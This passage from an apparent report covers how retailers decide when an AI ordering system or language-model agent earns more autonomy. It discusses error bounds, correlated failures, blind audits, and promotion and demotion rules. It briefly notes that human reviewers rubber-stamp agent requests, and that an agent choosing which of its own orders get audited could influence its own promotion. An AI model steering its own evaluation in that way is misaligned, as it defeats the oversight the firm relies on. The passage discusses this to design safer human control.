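Alibaba compared the results of its April 2025 rollout with a simulation of what the old system would have done. The simulation used actual delivery times, which makes the comparison fairer, but a one-day error in the simulation would be enough to erase the gain on imported products. Alibaba estimated that the rollout cut its stock by 350 million yuan and saved about 13.3 million yuan a year in capital costs. Turnover time for imported products was also 20% shorter in July and August 2025 than a year earlier, though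 Xie and colleagues acknowledge that other changes could have contributed. By October 2025 the system controlled over a million combinations of product and warehouse.

Alibaba aims to retrain the system about every six weeks, so the version running today may differ from the one in any published test. A firm that does the same should replay old data and repeat the fault tests after each retraining, even if it can't repeat the live trial.

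JD.com's figures for its planning agent are its own before-and-after comparison. Qi and colleagues report that the share of plans within 5% of the target accuracy rose by 22%, but a better sales season or more experienced planners could have had the same effect. The agent retrieves data, writes code to analyse it and prepares plans for staff, so the figures are weak evidence for how an agent that sends orders by itself would perform. Macy's chief operating officer, Tom Edwards, described the company's tool to investors as an AI "forecast overlay", which suggests that it adjusts forecasts. The trials with control groups all tested learned ordering models, so a retailer that cites them in support of a language-model agent is relying on evidence about different software.

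## When has the system earned more exceptions?

A live trial mostly measures routine orders, because most orders are routine. It can show that a system orders better than its predecessor on average without showing whether the system can cope with a supplier failure or a new product. Without a written rule for when to give the system more authority over a class of exceptions and when to take it back, a firm will tend to hand over exceptions when its planners are busy and nobody has time to check the results.

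### One class at a time

Suppose a system has placed 30,000 routine orders without a serious error and has also handled 12 supplier failures correctly. The routine orders are very weak evidence of how it handles supplier failures, when it has to find a substitute or split an order between other suppliers. Taken alone, the 12 correct decisions are compatible with an error rate as high as 22%, but the firm would miss this if it pooled them with the routine orders, because the combined record would look almost perfect.

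A firm should keep a separate record for each class of exception. *Flowr* (2026) describes a system for supermarket chains whose ordering agent refers an item to a person if the agent's confidence in the forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above its four-week average. Each condition could be its own class. A system might earn authority to handle jumps in demand, which are common, long before it earned authority to handle unreliable suppliers.

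Software teams face the same choice with coding agents. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) recommends that a team set the agent's autonomy for each class of work and record the setting as a versioned decision. In its example, the agent installs routine updates to third-party code by itself but needs an approved plan before it changes the login system. Over a quarter, the updates cause no incidents but two login changes raise serious questions, so the team continues to require an approved plan for login changes.

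Narrow classes make the evidence more relevant but slower to collect. If suppliers fail five times a week, collecting 300 cases takes more than a year. Merging supplier failures with late deliveries would provide more cases sooner, but this helps only if the system tends to get both wrong for the same reasons.

### What a clean record proves

If each decision goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n correct decisions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. When n is above about 30, the bound is close to

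p = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded their fellow surgeons of this rule because some were claiming to have operated without any deaths or complications.

| Decisions without a serious error | Highest error rate that remains plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 300 | 1% |
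| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

One serious error in 300 orders raises the upper bound on the serious error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. The firm then needs about 470 orders in total, with no further serious errors, to get back to 1%.

### Orders that fail together

The rule assumes that errors are independent, but orders placed on the same morning use the same forecasting model, sales file and promotion calendar. An error in the sales file could make hundreds of orders wrong at once. Hundreds of correct orders from one morning are therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of independent orders would be.

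Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review several reasons why software failures cluster. Difficult inputs may arrive one after another, as during a week-long promotion. An early failure may corrupt the software's internal state, as when an agent loses its record of open orders. Conditions may become steadily harder, as before Christmas. Salako and Zhao show that assuming test outcomes are independent can make reliability claims much too optimistic.

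Survey statisticians correct for this sort of clustering with the design effect. If m orders go out each day and the correlation between errors on the same day is ρ, then

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

ρ ranges from 0, when the orders in a day succeed or fail independently, to 1, when they all succeed or fail together. If the system places 1,000 orders a day for 30 days and ρ is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.05, or about 51. Dividing 30,000 by 51 gives roughly 590, so the clean record is equivalent to about 590 independent orders. The bound is then 3 ÷ 590, or about 0.5%, instead of the 0.01% it would be if all 30,000 orders were independent.

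This calculation is approximate because it applies the design effect, which describes the precision of an average, to a record with no errors. The firm also can't tell from a clean record how strongly serious errors are correlated, so it has to estimate ρ from smaller errors, such as ordinary forecast misses. Faults can also last longer than a day. If the same correlation applied to all orders in a week, the 30,000 orders would be equivalent to only about 85 independent ones, and the bound would be 3.5%.

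More orders per day barely help. At 10,000 orders a day, 30 days would still provide only as much evidence as about 600 independent orders. The firm needs more days of data. At the original volume, it would take about four years without a serious error to show a serious-error rate below 1 in 10,000.

Salako and Zhao found that in some circumstances an assessor should have less confidence in a system after seeing no failures than after seeing a few. A plausible reason is that an isolated failure, followed by a return to normal, is evidence that failures don't cluster, whereas with a clean record, the conditions that cause a long run of failures may not have arisen yet.

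### From an error rate to dollars

At an error rate of 0.5%, a system that places 1,000 orders a day could make five serious errors a day. If each error costs $500, the firm could lose about $2,500 a day, or more than $900,000 a year, even though the system had just placed 30,000 orders without a serious error.

This figure is useful for deciding how much money to put at risk, but it is a poor estimate of the likely loss. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using cautious upper bounds in later decisions can backfire. Suppose planners' own mistakes cost $1,500 a day. A firm that compares this with the $2,500 upper bound will keep the planners, even though the system's expected loss may be much lower. If the firm starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, the expected loss after the clean record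 is about $850 a day, while another common starting assumption gives about $420. Because supposedly neutral assumptions can give such different results, the firm does better to start from what it knows, such as how the system performed in simulation.

The calculation also assumes that every error costs $500, but an order like the one after the forgotten promotion can cost $9,000. The number of small errors doesn't show how large the worst one could be, and only a limit on orders can cap it.

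### Why approval rates prove so little

A planner's approvals seem to offer free evidence. If planners have approved 99% of the system's proposals for six months, why keep asking them?

A high approval rate is weak evidence that the system has earned more exceptions, partly because people often approve without checking. Anthropic found that users of its coding tool approved 97% of permission requests. In its experiment, paid testers caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands overall. If planners did as badly with 1,000 orders, of which 10 were wrong, they would reject one or two of the wrong ones. They would approve at least 99.8% of the total, assuming they rejected no good orders. A planner who approved every order without looking would give the system a 100% approval rate, and so the strongest case for more exceptions.

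Approval rates also depend on what people are asked to approve. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual requests.

Some proposed designs nevertheless use the rate at which people override or correct an agent to decide whether to give it more autonomy. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), which describes agents that repair computer networks, includes the override rate among its criteria for promotion. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, also base promotion on a low rate of human corrections, but they acknowledge that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting errors to monitor reviewers' attention. An override rate works better as an alarm, because a sudden rise is a good reason to investigate.

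A planner sees only the orders the system escalates. If 980 of the day's 1,000 orders go out automatically, even a perfect review of the other 20 gives no direct information about the 980. The system is also designed to escalate unusual orders, so the firm can't assume that the rest have the same error rate.

### Blind checks on automatic orders

The remedy is to review a random sample of the system's automatic decisions, including decisions to order nothing. The software picks, say, 20 each day. A planner is given the data from the audit trail as they stood that morning and chooses a quantity before seeing the system's.

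The planner may be wrong too, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the system made an error. The firm has to wait until the goods have sold, which takes about 17 days for a surplus like the one in the example. It can then calculate what the system's order cost and what the planner's and the baseline formula's quantities would have cost. If either alternative would have saved more than, say, $500, the order counts as a serious error. The firm includes the baseline because a planner can make the same mistake as the system, as the duty planner did after the forgotten promotion.

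*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out similar principles for judging a self-driving car's safety monitor. The assessor should decide in advance what counts as correct and apply that rule independently of the monitor's own score. Interventions need special care, because a car that brakes and avoids a crash might have avoided it without braking. Likewise, if a planner raises an order and the shelf stays full, the firm has to work out what would have happened with the original order before it can say whether the planner was right to change it.

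Salako and Muhammad also show that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. An ordering record should therefore separate surpluses from shortages, since ten surpluses of tinned food may cost less than one suppressed order that goes unnoticed for a week.

Sampling is efficient when orders share faults. Twenty orders a day for 30 days is 600 orders. With a ρ of 0.05, the design effect is 1.95, so the sample is equivalent to about 308 independent orders. If none of them is faulty, the upper bound on the fault rate is about 1%. Checking all 30,000 orders would lower the bound only to 0.5% and, at two minutes each, would take 1,000 hours instead of 20. Sampling 20 orders a day for 90 days would lower it to about 0.3% and take 60 hours.

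A random sample will contain few supplier failures or new products. The firm should sample rare classes more heavily, or check every case if there are only a few each week.

### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a firm promises to give the system more autonomy once it has placed 300 orders in a row without a serious error, and restarts the count after every error. A system that gets 2% of its orders seriously wrong can pass this test, even though the rule seems to require an error rate below 1%. The system has only a 0.2% chance of getting through any particular 300 orders without a serious error. But at 1,000 orders a day it has many chances, and the probability of such a run within 30 days is about 75%, even if errors are independent.

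Weber and Taneja reduce the problem by using non-overlapping groups of orders for promotion checks. When the same month of orders is divided into 100 groups of 300, the bad system has about a 21% chance of passing at least once. That is still too high, so the firm also has to limit the number of attempts. If it allows three attempts and requires 410 clean orders in each instead of 300, a system with an error rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing any of them.

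Under Weber and Taneja's full rule, an agent earns promotion only if its correction rate is below a fixed limit and lower than it was three groups earlier. An agent that never needed correcting could not be promoted, because its rate could not fall. Their pilot tested the quality of an agent's written answers, not the promotion rule, so the rule remains a proposal.

Repeated checks also make comparisons between two systems less reliable. If the systems are equally good and a manager tests for a difference every week at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist rises to about 19% after ten weeks. A manager who favours the new system may stop the trial in a week when it happens to be ahead. A firm should fix the length of the trial and the dates of any interim decisions before it starts. It can still stop the trial early if the system is causing harm.

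### The promotion file

Before a firm promotes a class, someone should write a short file making the case for it. The illustrative example below concerns established items with a long shelf life. The system currently needs approval for orders above 190 units, and the supply manager wants to raise the threshold to 300. The class has about five such orders a day. Planners already see all of them, so the firm can compare each of the system's original proposals with later sales.

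| Part of the file | Example |
|---|---|
| Authority requested | Send orders of 191 to 300 units without approval |
| Versions tested | Forecast 14, agent model 3, prompt 6, settings 31 |
| Error bound | 0.6%: no serious errors in 600 proposals over 120 days, worth about 500 independent ones |
| Cost at that bound | About $15 a day, at $500 an error |
| Worst loss | $4,200 of surplus on one item, because of the 1,500-unit ceiling; $15,000 of orders a day for the class |
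| Tested rollback | 20 items ran on the fallback policy for a week; one supplier confirmed a test cancellation |
| Reviewer capacity | 50 of 60 daily reviews in use, including 20 blind checks; demotion would add 5 |
| Named approver | Head of finance, at the supply manager's request |
| Expiry | 1 November, before the Christmas season |

The worst possible loss matters more than the error bound if the two conflict. A class with an error bound of 0.1% and no limit on losses is a worse candidate for an exception than one with a bound of 2% and a maximum loss of $200.

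The system should supply data for the file but have no power to approve it. In Weber and Taneja's design, an agent can't promote itself, and each promotion requires a recorded decision by a person. The agent also shouldn't choose which of its orders go into the sample, because that would let it influence its own promotion.

### Taking authority back

Demoting a system should be easier than promoting it. Demoting a good system for a week adds some reviewing, while a bad system that isn't demoted may keep spending money until somebody stops it. Weber and Taneja let software demote an agent automatically but require new evidence and a person's decision to restore its authority. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* applies automatic demotion to each category of incident separately, so failures in one category don't stop the agent's work in the others.

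| Trigger for the class | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| Drift: forecast errors over two weeks are 50% larger than in the trial | Return the threshold to 190 units |
| A hard limit blocks two proposed orders in a week | Return the threshold to 190 units |
| A sales file or promotion calendar is missing | Use the fallback policy until the data arrive |
| Two serious errors in the last 300 sampled orders | Require approval for all orders above the baseline range |
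| Any single loss above $5,000 | Stop the system for this class until the supply manager restarts it |

The trigger for demotion, two errors in 300, is a compromise. A system with a 0.1% error rate would reach it about 4% of the time by bad luck, and one with a 1% error rate would reach it about 80% of the time. If one error were enough, the more accurate system would be demoted 26% of the time, and its authority would keep going up and down.

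Blocked orders are on the list even though they cost nothing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that developers should respond to near misses instead of waiting for crashes to accumulate, because near misses are usually much more common and so provide information sooner. An order blocked by a hard limit is a near miss, and so is a delivery that arrives with only five units left on the shelf.

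A firm also has to decide where the demoted orders go. If a class with 500 orders a day returns to a planner who can check 60, the planner will either approve them without looking or let the deadline pass. For large classes, it is safer to let the fallback policy set the routine quantities and send the planner only the most unusual orders.

### When old evidence expires

A record of good orders shows how one version of the system performed under one set of conditions. *Soei* (2026), which deals with overseeing coding agents, proposes granting autonomy by class of task and withdrawing it automatically if repeated tests or live results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. When the new results show no decline but are few, it is difficult to decide how much of the old record still counts.

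*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that all the old evidence carries over if an assessor is certain that a new version or place is no more dangerous than the old one. People are rarely certain, and in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculated what happens when an assessor is only 90% sure. In their example, a self-driving car moves from winter to summer conditions, and 1,000 failure-free winter cases replace only about 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer cases, the first 1,000 winter cases raise the assessor's confidence from about 84% to 90%, and further winter cases add little.

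The exact exchange rate depends on that example's assumptions, so a retailer shouldn't copy it. The example also involves a change from harder conditions to easier ones, with the same software. A grocer going into December has no reason to expect easier conditions, so ordinary autumn orders should count for less.

| Change | New evidence needed |
|---|---|
| New language model, or a new version of a hosted one | Repeat the replay and fault tests, lower the limits and start a new blind sample for every class the agent decides |
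| New prompt or tool | Repeat the fault tests and start a new sample for the classes affected |
| Retrained forecast | Repeat the replay and fault tests, and investigate any class whose orders change markedly |
| New supplier | Treat its orders as a separate class until it has a delivery record |
| New season or a large promotion | Check against the same season last year, and keep lower limits until the first results are in |

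Frequent updates limit how low an error rate a firm can demonstrate. If a firm retrained its system every six weeks, as Alibaba aims to, and each retraining invalidated the earlier evidence, checking 20 orders a day would give it only 840 checks before the next update. With a ρ of 0.05, it could never show an error rate below about 0.7%. It can partly avoid this by changing one component at a time, so that evidence about the others remains valid. It should test small changes too, since a single sentence in a prompt can alter how an agent treats every supplier's email.

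### The argument over pace

Waiting for better evidence costs money if planners order worse than the system. Suppose planners' mistakes cost $3,000 a day and the system's mistakes cost $1,000. Each month of delay would then waste about $60,000. People can do worse than a system: merchants at a car parts retailer lowered its profits by overriding one, though they were choosing which parts to drop rather than reordering stock.

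RAND, an American research organisation, makes the best-known case against waiting in its work on self-driving cars. In one scenario from *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, the cars go on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, improve until they are about 90% safer, and save an estimated 1.1 million lives over 50 years. RAND compared this policy with waiting until cars were 75% or 90% safer. Waiting did not reduce long-run deaths under any of the conditions it tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

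The model assumes that the cars are 10% safer when they go on sale. A firm deciding whether to promote an ordering system doesn't know that the system is better, and it is least certain about rare, large losses. Suppose a system saves $300 a day compared with planners during a trial, but each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that affects every item and costs $500,000. The fault costs an average of $500 a day, so the system is $200 a day worse than the planners. A 90-day trial has a 91% chance of missing the fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the firm would need to run the trial for about eight years.

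Both sides can therefore be right about the same system, because delay wastes money on ordinary days and no affordable trial can rule out a disastrous one. They can resolve the disagreement by reducing the possible loss rather than arguing over how many more weeks to test. If a limit on total orders would stop the faulty run at $20,000, the fault costs an average of $20 a day, and the system is $280 a day better than the planners.

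### How authority can grow from small limits

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) uses a system's record of safe operation to work out how much longer it can run before the chance of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. This doesn't require proof that the system will be safe for its whole life.

Suppose a firm is 92% confident, before it starts, that the system has no fault that could cause a serious loss. The system then runs for 30 days without a serious loss. The firm doesn't know how often a fault would cause one, so the method assumes the most dangerous frequency, which is low enough for the fault to have probably stayed hidden so far but high enough for it to appear soon. At that frequency, a fault had about a 69% chance of staying hidden for 30 days, so the clean month reduces the probability that one exists from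 8% to about 5.7%. If a fault exists, it has about an 84% chance of causing a serious loss in the next 150 days. The chance of a serious loss in that time is therefore 5.7% × 84%, or just under 5%.

| Confidence beforehand that there is no serious fault | How long 30 clean days justify continuing, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50% | 6 days |
| 82% | 30 days |
| 88% | 60 days |
| 92% | 150 days |
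| Almost 95% | 3,000 days |

In the last row, 30 clean days seem to justify eight more years, but the firm had nearly all of that confidence before the 30 days began. If its initial confidence was too high, the method will give a wrong answer even when the arithmetic is correct.

The firm can use the extra time to expand instead. It might start with 20 items for 30 days, then use the same allowance to run 100 items for the next 30 days and 600 for the 30 after that. After 90 days without a serious loss, it could run all 2,000 items for 54 days before reconsidering. But this counts each item separately, and a fault in the promotion calendar could affect all 2,000 on the same morning. The limit on total spending should therefore grow more slowly than the number of items.

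*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes aircraft certification in similar terms. Flight tests can't show that a new type of aircraft will be safe for decades, but they may be enough to justify flying a few aircraft for the first six months. Experience from those months then helps justify flying a larger fleet for the next six. JD.com has also expanded cautiously. Zhao and colleagues report that its new model controlled 331 products in production in October 2025, after the September trial.

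The method assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single accident destroys the confidence completely. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer results to predict winter. They also doubt that anyone could believe a complex machine-learning system is free of faults, though a simple safety monitor in a controlled setting might be. In replenishment, a learned forecast or an agent will certainly make mistakes. A claim that it will cause no loss above $5,000 is more plausible than a claim that it will make no mistakes, because the loss depends mainly on hard limits that are simple enough to test thoroughly.

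The firm also has to allow for the delay before it learns of a mistake. If bad orders add $500 of surplus stock a day and nobody notices for 17 days, when the goods should have sold, the surplus will have reached $8,500. A firm willing to risk $5,000 on a new class should therefore start with a daily limit of about $290.

### Why "untouched by people" is a poor target

Managers often measure progress by the share of orders that go out without human intervention. This share is easy to count and reflects how much planners' time the system saves, but raising the approval thresholds increases it immediately, whether or not the orders improve.

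Suppose two firms each place 2,000 orders a day. The first places 99% of them without human review and loses $4,000 a day to bad orders. The second places 97% without review and loses $1,500. Its 40 extra reviews cost $4 each, or $160 a day, so the second firm is $2,340 a day better off.

The target for the share of untouched orders also discourages the checks that make promotion safe. Each blind review counts as a touched order unless the firm excludes it, so a manager can improve the figure by sampling fewer orders. It would be better to set a target for the total cost of surpluses, shortages and reviews in each class, and accept whatever share of untouched orders makes that cost lowest.
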